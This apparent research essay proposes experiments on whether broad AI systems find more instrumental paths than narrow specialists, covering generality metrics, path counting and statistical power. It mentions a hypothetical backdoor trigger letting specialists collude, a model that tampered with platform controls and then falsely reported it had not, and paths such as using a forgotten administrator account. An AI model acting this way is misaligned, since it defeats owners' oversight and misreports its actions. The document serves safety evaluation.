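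Such a group has a harder time discovering instrumental paths. The three programs found their path only because the owner's rules happened to link a late reply to an invoice. A different path, such as asking a supplier for a discount on computing, would need a rule that nobody wrote. To find new paths, at least one member of the group needs some information about what the others can do.

Leitão Filho and colleagues propose the obvious solution, a general model that receives each request and passes it to the right specialist. This keeps the specialists' reliability, but a broad system again controls the plan. If the general model can also break a large task into parts and send each part to a different specialist, the group has both the general model's breadth and the specialists' depth.

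Splitting the work still helps the owner, who can see the messages. The owner could require approval for every invoice, or stop the server program from reading reports about e-mail. A general system can make the same plan internally, where people are far less likely to notice it.

That advantage disappears if the specialists collude. Bengio and colleagues raise this risk for narrow systems that a more general system has trained. Suppose a general system trained the server program and the payment program, and taught them that an invoice number ending in 77 means "pay without asking". Each program would pass any test of narrowness, and the messages between them would look like ordinary invoices. Besides knowing what each program could do, an owner who wanted independent specialists would also need to know who or what trained them.

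### The case for preferring specialised systems

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that developers should build specialised systems where they can. They draw on machine learning, computer security and the social sciences, and particularly emphasise that engineers can state precisely what a system with one job should do and check whether it does it, which they can't do for a system that is supposed to do everything.

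They also argue that the usual objections to specialisation are much weaker when the worker is a machine. They see no reason to worry about algorithms doing one small task all day, though this bores people and can damage their health. Companies often gain by combining many activities, but this can also spread the damage when something goes wrong. Their example is a 2023 attack on Microsoft's cloud services, which they say may have endangered all of its customers because the services were so closely connected.

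The statistical objection is stronger. Stein's paradox shows that estimating three or more unrelated quantities together can give a lower total expected error than estimating them separately. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that this gives some theoretical support to training on many domains, but reply that it leaves out the computation required and assumes that all the data is safe to learn from. If some of the data is private, a general system may reveal it, and if someone has tampered with one part, the damage can spread to the rest.

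Making a system narrow has other drawbacks. Leitão Filho and colleagues admit that a model trained only on beams can't apply what it has learned to plates, and that the edge of a domain is often unclear. They did not compare Mini-Enedina with a general model fine-tuned on the same problems, so they can't say whether leaving out other training data made it better at them. Filtering also wastes data. Shilov and colleagues note that when one filter for hazardous biology caught 98 per cent of the documents it was meant to catch, only 44 per cent of those it removed belonged to that category.

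These costs will depend partly on what makes general models capable. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. A model's breadth may come from many separate skills, in which case developers should be able to copy the ones they need into a smaller system. Or it may come from a single general method of solving problems. It could then be hard to build a narrow system as strong as a general one, because the ability that makes it good in one domain would also make it good in others.

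El-Mhamdi and colleagues also concede that generality may be in the interest of a system that aims to be autonomous and resilient, even when it isn't in the interest of those who depend on the system. They have organisations and countries in mind as well as software. But if the point holds for AI agents, a specialised agent that could learn the skills of another domain would have an instrumental reason to do so and become more general.

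## Which comparisons would test the claim?

Testing the claim requires a measure of breadth, a fair way to count instrumental paths, and systems that differ in breadth and little else. Researchers have built parts of such a test for other purposes, but no published study appears to have compared broad and narrow systems by the number of instrumental paths they find.

### Measuring breadth

The simplest measure counts the domains in which a system reaches a set standard. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a paper on how to interpret AI performance, uses a variant that gives a model 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of several cognitive domains and combines the results into a number between 0 and 1. With a simple average, a model that is mediocre in every domain gets the same 0.5 as one that is excellent in half of them and useless in the rest, so the score mixes breadth with depth.

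Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, proposed a way to separate the two. They plot the share of problems a system solves against the difficulty of the problems. If ψ(*h*) is the share solved at difficulty *h*, then

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

spread *S* = √(2 ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h* − Ψ²)

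generality = 1 / *S*

Capability is the area under the curve. If a system solves every problem up to some difficulty and none beyond it, its spread is zero and its generality is infinite, even if that difficulty is low. Spread grows when a system solves hard problems but fails easy ones, which usually means it neglects some kinds of problem altogether. A rescaled version of generality runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for a system whose success doesn't depend on difficulty.

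Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and that ten domains each contain the same mix of problems:

| System | Capability | Spread | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | +1 |
| Solves everything up to difficulty 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Solves everything in five domains, nothing elsewhere | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Solves everything in one domain, nothing elsewhere | 1 | 3 | 0 |

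The measure distinguishes a shallow generalist from a narrow expert with the same capability, which an average score can't do. However, it doesn't count domains. The one-domain expert and the five-domain expert both have a rescaled generality of zero, and the unscaled version ranks the one-domain expert as more general because its spread is smaller. An experimenter interested in breadth should also report the number of domains in which a model meets each of several performance standards.

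High capability does not always come with high generality in real data. On a letter-series test, two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people tested, because they missed easy series with other patterns. Among 496 people solving mazes, the correlation between capability and rescaled generality was only 0.03. It was 0.92 in an object-recognition test, although Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think the set-up may have caused this.

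The results also depend on how one defines difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers, the most general was a kind of decision tree under one definition and a support vector machine, a different type of classifier, under another. Comparing the difficulty of a contract with that of a database repair would be even harder.

### Breadth and average capability

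Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, noted that it was unclear whether the best-performing AI methods were also the most general. Researchers have since used factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities that could explain why benchmark scores rise and fall together. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains how this method applies to language models, with tasks in place of test questions and models in place of people.

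These analyses usually find one large common factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 per cent, with up to three factors larger than chance would produce. Epoch AI's post *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half. The number of factors varies between studies, and the *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that omit some relevant abilities.

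Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the largest component's share fell from 92 to 64 per cent when reasoning models arrived. This might mean models are becoming more specialised, but the later figure comes from only four models. He also warns that combining old and new models inflates the correlations, because the newer models are better at everything.

A large common factor shows that a model's score in one domain helps to predict its score in another, but not that any particular model is broad. In the maze test, no factor explained more than 12.3 per cent of the variation, yet some individuals were very general.

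Benchmark scores share a common factor, which makes breadth hard to isolate. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not far below the 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. Models that are strong in one domain and weak in the others are therefore rare in its data.

The post on benchmark scores describes two possible reasons why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In the "deep" world, performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on one ability, so a developer can only improve everything together. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want it. An experimenter can vary breadth only if the world is at least partly contingent. The post gives slight evidence that it is. A second, borderline component in the scores separates models that are good at acting with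 tools but weaker at vision and mathematics, and the models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude.

A breadth test should sample the domains that differ most. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimates a direction of ability for each of many academic subjects. Most of these directions lie close to the general direction, but some, including those for college mathematics and physics, clearly depart from it. Adding another subject whose direction is close to the general one would probably reveal little more about breadth.

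### Counting paths

Before any system starts, the experimenters should list the instrumental paths in the test environment. If they decide afterwards what counts as a path, they may credit one system with an idea that they dismissed in another. For the program in the shop, the list could include asking the owner for a larger budget, moving work to an idle server and using a forgotten administrator account. People from several fields should contribute, because security engineers would mostly think of security paths, which would favour a system specialised in security.

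Some systems will find paths that nobody listed, as the Astra models did in AISI's Zero Energy network. Judges who don't know which system found each path can assess these paths by the same rules and report them separately.

The experimenters also need a rule for when two paths are distinct. They could list safeguards, such as disabling one account or revoking one permission, and treat two paths as distinct if some safeguard on the list closes one but not the other. Two passwords to the same account would then count as one path, because disabling the account closes both. Adding "change one password" to the list would make them count as two. A finer list therefore produces higher counts, so a convincing result should hold with both fine and coarse lists.

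Each path needs three scores from separate copies of the environment, since a question about possible routes might prompt a system to take one:

- For discovery, the system explores the environment and lists every route to its goal that it can see.
- For execution, the experimenters give it permission and tell it to follow a particular path.
- For choice, it does the task without any mention of the inventory.

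A system could score well on discovery by guessing, so the environment should contain false leads, such as notes about a spare server that no longer exists. A system might also not report a path it has noticed, so any path it takes in an ordinary run counts as discovered too. The test would still miss a path that the system notices but neither reports nor takes.

A program should score execution and choice from the state of the computer, because a model's own report can be false. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' office tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro modified the platform's controls and then reported that it had avoided bypassing them. The researchers also record task completion and use of the shortcut separately, so a system that takes the shortcut but fails the task is still counted as having taken it.

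The number of paths found depends on the number of runs. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species in samples of different sizes, and they solve it with rarefaction, which calculates how many species a smaller sample would probably have contained. Suppose a system makes *N* runs and finds path *i* in *N_i* of them. The expected number of distinct paths in *n* of those runs, picked at random, is

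the sum over all paths *i* of [1 − C(*N* − *N_i*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)]

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the probability that none of the *n* runs contains path *i*.

For example, a generalist makes 20 runs and finds five paths, which appear in 10, 4, 2, 1 and 1 of the runs. A specialist makes 10 runs and finds four paths. A random 10 of the generalist's runs would include its five paths with probabilities 1.00, 0.96, 0.76, 0.50 and 0.50, or about 3.7 paths on average, so its lead of five to four came from the extra runs.

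Experimenters can't use rarefaction to predict what a longer experiment would find. The earlier calculation with repeated attempts showed that a broad system may overtake a specialist only after many runs, so they should report the expected count at every sample size. If one system uses far more computation per run, they should also compare the counts at equal computation.

### Changing the final goal

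An inventory may contain only shortcuts for one task, so the experimenters have to keep the environment and change the goal.

Suppose the narrow system specialises in computing. Its eight goals could include speeding up a website, repairing a database, compressing old records and finding a fault in a program. The experimenters could take each path on the system's behalf and check whether this makes success at each goal more likely. They might call a path convergent if it helps with at least six of the eight goals. Gaining time on an idle server could qualify. Tampering with the website's speed test would help with only one goal, so it would count as a task exploit.

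A system that finds the idle server only when repairing the database has found a useful step, but this is little evidence that it would find that step when pursuing other goals. A second score could count only the paths a system finds under most of the goals they would help achieve. The test should also include goals for which a path is useless, to check whether the system proposes it anyway.

All eight goals have to lie within the specialist's domain, because otherwise the specialist would fail the honest work too. A path that helps with eight computing goals might not help with running a bakery or negotiating a lease, so the test covers a narrower form of convergence than Bostrom's thesis.

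### How many runs are enough

Small differences in rates take many runs to detect. Suppose that a specialist takes a path in 5 per cent of runs and a generalist in 10 per cent. The experimenters want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none. If the two rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their average is *p*, the number of runs for each system is

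*n* = [1.96 √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p* = 0.075, the bracket is about 1.042. Squaring it gives about 1.086, and dividing that by 0.05² gives about 435 runs for each system. Each model had 168 runs on the office tasks, which would provide the same power only for a larger gap, such as 5 per cent versus 14 per cent.

The formula applies to independent runs, but runs on the same task tend to have similar results. Three of the seven office tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 shortcuts. The usual correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With 15 runs per task and a correlation of 0.1, each system needs 2.4 times as many runs, or about 1,040. Giving both systems the same tasks partly offsets this increase, and adding new tasks helps more than repeating old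 ones.

### Low-stakes sandboxes

These comparisons don't require dangerous tasks. The environment can be an isolated computer with invented customers, worthless credits and no internet connection, and most of the instrumental paths can be ordinary, such as saving a backup or requesting more time. The experimenters should check the isolation before every batch of runs, because a configuration error connected one of Anthropic's test environments to the internet.

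Results from artificial settings may not carry over to real work. Uuk and colleagues could not confidently generalise the results of any study they reviewed beyond the experiment, and they suspect that responsible research can't produce results that would allow this for the most dangerous properties. An artificial setting may distort a comparison between two systems less than it distorts an estimate of how often either misbehaves. But if only the broad system recognises the setting as a test, the comparison could also be wrong.

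Five comparisons could use these methods:

| Comparison | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| General model and narrowed copies | Domains in the training data | Model size, amount of training, tools and prompts |
| General and domain-only models | Whether training covers many domains or one | Total training compute, model design, tools and prompts |
| One general model and a group of specialists | Whether one system or several hold the knowledge | Tools, permissions and total computation |
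| Factorial experiment | Breadth, tool access and inference compute, in every combination | Tasks, prompts and training method |
| Regression across many models | Breadth, as it already differs between models | Tasks and scaffold, with a statistical adjustment for capability |

### A general model and its narrowed copies

A developer could train one general model and several copies that never see certain domains, such as finance, law or medicine. Filtering these domains out of the training data is safer than having a model unlearn them afterwards. The developer should replace the removed text with other text, so that every model trains on the same amount, and then give every model the same training in using tools.

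If breadth matters, the copies should find fewer paths even when they do the honest work equally well, and the loss should grow quickly as more domains are removed. For example, if there are 20 domains and each path needs three, removing one domain eliminates 15 per cent of the possible paths, and removing ten eliminates 89 per cent. A sceptic would expect almost no loss as long as the copies keep their computing skills, because a good hacker can find most of the useful paths without knowing any law.

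On these figures, removing a single subject, as most filtering experiments do, would be a weak test. A fall of 15 per cent is easy to miss, and it could be due to the particular subject removed rather than the loss of breadth. If a copy without finance finds few paths and a copy without medieval history finds as many as before, finance is important, but breadth itself may not be. Removing random sets of domains would help to separate the effect of how many domains are removed from the effect of which ones.

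A general loss of ability could be mistaken for an effect of breadth, so the experimenters would have to retest each copy's computing skill after filtering. They could also miss a real effect if the original model finds no paths, because the copies can't then find fewer. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, might be too small for long tasks with tools.

The experimenters should run the test both with and without relevant manuals in the sandbox, because a narrowed copy can recover part of what it lacks by reading. This would also show whether the copy knows what to look up.

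### General and domain-only models with equal compute

Training a specialist from scratch on data from a single domain rules out hidden knowledge of other domains. But if all its training compute goes to that one domain, it will probably learn the domain more deeply than the general model does. If both models then find the same number of instrumental paths, it could mean that breadth has no effect, or that the specialist's greater depth has offset the effect of breadth.

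The developer could save versions of both models throughout training and compare them at equal compute and at equal skill in the honest work. The first comparison shows what a developer gets for a given budget, and the second comes closer to isolating the effect of breadth. A supporter of the claim would expect the general model to find more paths at equal skill, mainly ones that cross domains. A sceptic would expect the specialist to find as many paths as the general model at equal skill, and more at equal compute.

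How the models are trained can determine whether a generalist or a specialist looks better. *SEAgent* (2025) trained agents to operate computer programs. A generalist trained on all the programs from the start did worse than agents that each specialised in one. A second generalist, which first learned to imitate the specialists' successful runs and was then trained further, did better than the specialists combined. However, the second generalist also benefited from the compute spent on the specialists, so the comparison did not hold total compute equal.

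Neither developer should supply the tasks. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), which reviews systems that test computer security by attacking it, reports that specialised and general systems rarely face the same benchmarks. One specialised system, PentestAgent, scored 74.2 per cent on its own set of targets and 21 per cent on a shared one. The survey also warns that specialised knowledge can be brittle, so an agent that knows common configuration faults may miss an unfamiliar fault, even within its own domain.

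### One general model and a group of specialists

Comparing a general model with a group of specialists would show whether discovering more paths requires the knowledge to be in one system. A supporter of the claim would expect the general model to discover more, because it can connect facts that the specialists hold separately. Someone who favours specialists would expect the group to discover as many if its members can exchange messages, and perhaps to carry out more of them. *Economy of Minds* (2026) gives some support for the expectation that specialists would carry out more paths. In its experiment, an agent that only searched company filings became more careful about dates, totals and exact wording as its instructions evolved, while an agent with every tool had to attend to all such concerns at once.

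Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) provide a useful template in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group across 260 configurations, using the same tools, prompts and compute. Groups did up to 80.8 per cent better than the single agent on financial reasoning and up to 70 per cent worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. Long instrumental paths are probably more like the planning tasks. But the groups were made up of general models and the study measured task success, so it tests the effect of how agents are organised rather than how broad each model's capabilities are.

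Groups of agents often look better than single agents because they use more computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group beat one attempt by a single agent. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts and combine them. The paper proposes recording six resources: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, number of independent attempts and use of external tools. A group's gain should count only if the single agent used at least as much of each resource the experimenters chose to match.

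He also gives a formula for the number of attempts that would use as many tokens as a group. If *K* agents work for *T* rounds and read each other's latest messages, the number is

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

where *r* is the share of an attempt's tokens that belong to the answer rather than the prompt. Three specialists working for two rounds, with answers as long as their prompts, use as much as nine attempts by one agent. A general model that got only one attempt would be at a large disadvantage.

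*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) finds that single agents match or beat groups with the same reasoning budget on questions that require several linked facts. That result may not apply to true specialists. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when all agents start with the same evidence, exchanging messages can't give them new information about the answer, although it may help them process what they have. Specialists start with different knowledge, so their messages could add new information.

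His example also shows that a group's abilities can be hard to notice. Suppose three people each see one coin toss, and they want to know whether the number of heads is odd. Seeing one or two of the coins doesn't help answer the question, but seeing all three settles it. Similarly, any two specialists could fail to notice an instrumental path that needs a third. A group may also fail to combine the evidence its members hold. In one of his experiments, agents with different pieces of evidence debated a question with four options and did worse than random guessing.

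The specialists should follow fixed rules for passing messages, because a general model coordinating them would make the group broad again. A third arm, with several copies of the general model following the same rules, would separate the effect of working in a group from the effect of specialisation. Each specialist should also have access to every tool, or the comparison will partly measure differences in tool access.

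### Breadth, tools and reasoning together

A factorial experiment would test every combination of breadth, tool access and inference compute, which gives eight cells if each factor has two levels. A supporter of the claim would expect the generalist to find more paths than the specialist in most comparisons, with a larger lead when it has more tools and compute. A sceptic would expect the lead to disappear once both systems have the same tools and compute.

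The following counts are invented. They show how many distinct convergent paths each system carries out, given the same number of runs and the same inference compute. A shell is a command line through which a system can run almost any program on its computer.

| | No shell | Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 3 | 4 |
| Generalist | 3 | 9 |

The two systems find the same number of paths without a shell, but the generalist finds five more when both have one. An experiment without a shell would suggest that breadth makes no difference. If only the generalist had a shell, it would find six more paths than the specialist, but that difference would mix the effects of breadth and access. The average effect of breadth over both columns is 2.5 paths, which describes neither condition. If the counts were real, an owner could remove the generalist's whole advantage by withholding the shell.

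But the tie has more than one possible explanation. The environment may contain only three paths that don't require a shell, in which case both systems found all of them. Or the generalist may have noticed nine paths in both conditions but lacked the means to carry out six of them. The size of the inventory would show whether the first explanation is right, and scoring discovery separately from execution would show whether the second is.

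The generalist's lead when the systems have a shell is also ambiguous, because it may come from greater skill with the command line, which is an advantage in depth. The experimenters could match the systems on ordinary shell tasks, but this would remove any part of the advantage in tool use that comes from breadth. The comparison would then measure the direct effect of breadth rather than its total effect.

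An interaction, meaning a difference between two differences, takes more data to detect than a simple difference. With rates of about 5 and 10 per cent, detecting a five-point interaction would take roughly twice as many runs per cell as detecting a five-point difference, and four cells instead of two. The total therefore rises from about 870 runs to about 3,500. Also testing two levels of inference compute would double the number of cells again, so a small team would do better to start by varying only breadth and tools.

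### A regression across many models

The cheapest design uses models that already exist. The experimenters would give all of them the same tasks and scaffold, then fit an equation such as

log(expected paths) = *a* + *b*₁ × average capability + *b*₂ × breadth + *b*₃ × skill in the task's domain + an adjustment for each developer

A supporter of the claim would expect *b*₂ to be positive, meaning that the broader of two equally capable models finds more paths, while a sceptic would expect it to be close to zero.

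The equation needs a measure of breadth that doesn't rise automatically with capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model one capability number, so any specialisation appears as an error in the predicted scores. The bifactor model in *AI Cartography* (2026) represents specialisation directly by treating each score as the sum of general ability, an ability specific to that benchmark, and error. If the experimenters group benchmarks by domain, an AI model with specific scores near zero is about as good in each domain as its average predicts, while one with large positive and negative scores is lopsided. The method assumes that general and specific abilities are unrelated, which *AI Cartography* itself describes as unlikely.

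The closest existing study is Zhao and colleagues' comparison of specification gaming with scores on MMLU, but it has no separate measure of breadth.

Adding a measure of breadth would not be enough if breadth were closely correlated with capability. If the correlation were 0.9, the variance of the estimate of *b*₂ would be 1 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, times what it would be with no correlation, so the study would need about five times as many models for the same precision. Release dates add to the problem, as Krakauer's warning suggests, but comparing models released within a few months of each other would reduce it.

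Differences between developers are another source of error. The component that Epoch AI jokingly calls "Claudiness" describes a profile of abilities, but it also largely separates Anthropic's models from other companies' models. A regression might therefore attribute Claude Opus 4.6's clean record in the office tasks to its profile even if the cause was Anthropic's safety training. The adjustment for developers helps only if each developer contributes several models with different profiles.

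Almost all the models in such a study would be general, so it would compare fairly broad models with slightly broader ones. Adding true specialists such as Mini-Enedina would widen the range, but they differ so much from the other models in size and training that they might determine the whole result. Even Kim and colleagues' regression, which drew on experiments with equal tools, prompts and compute, explained only 37 per cent of the variation in results when they tested it on data they had left out.
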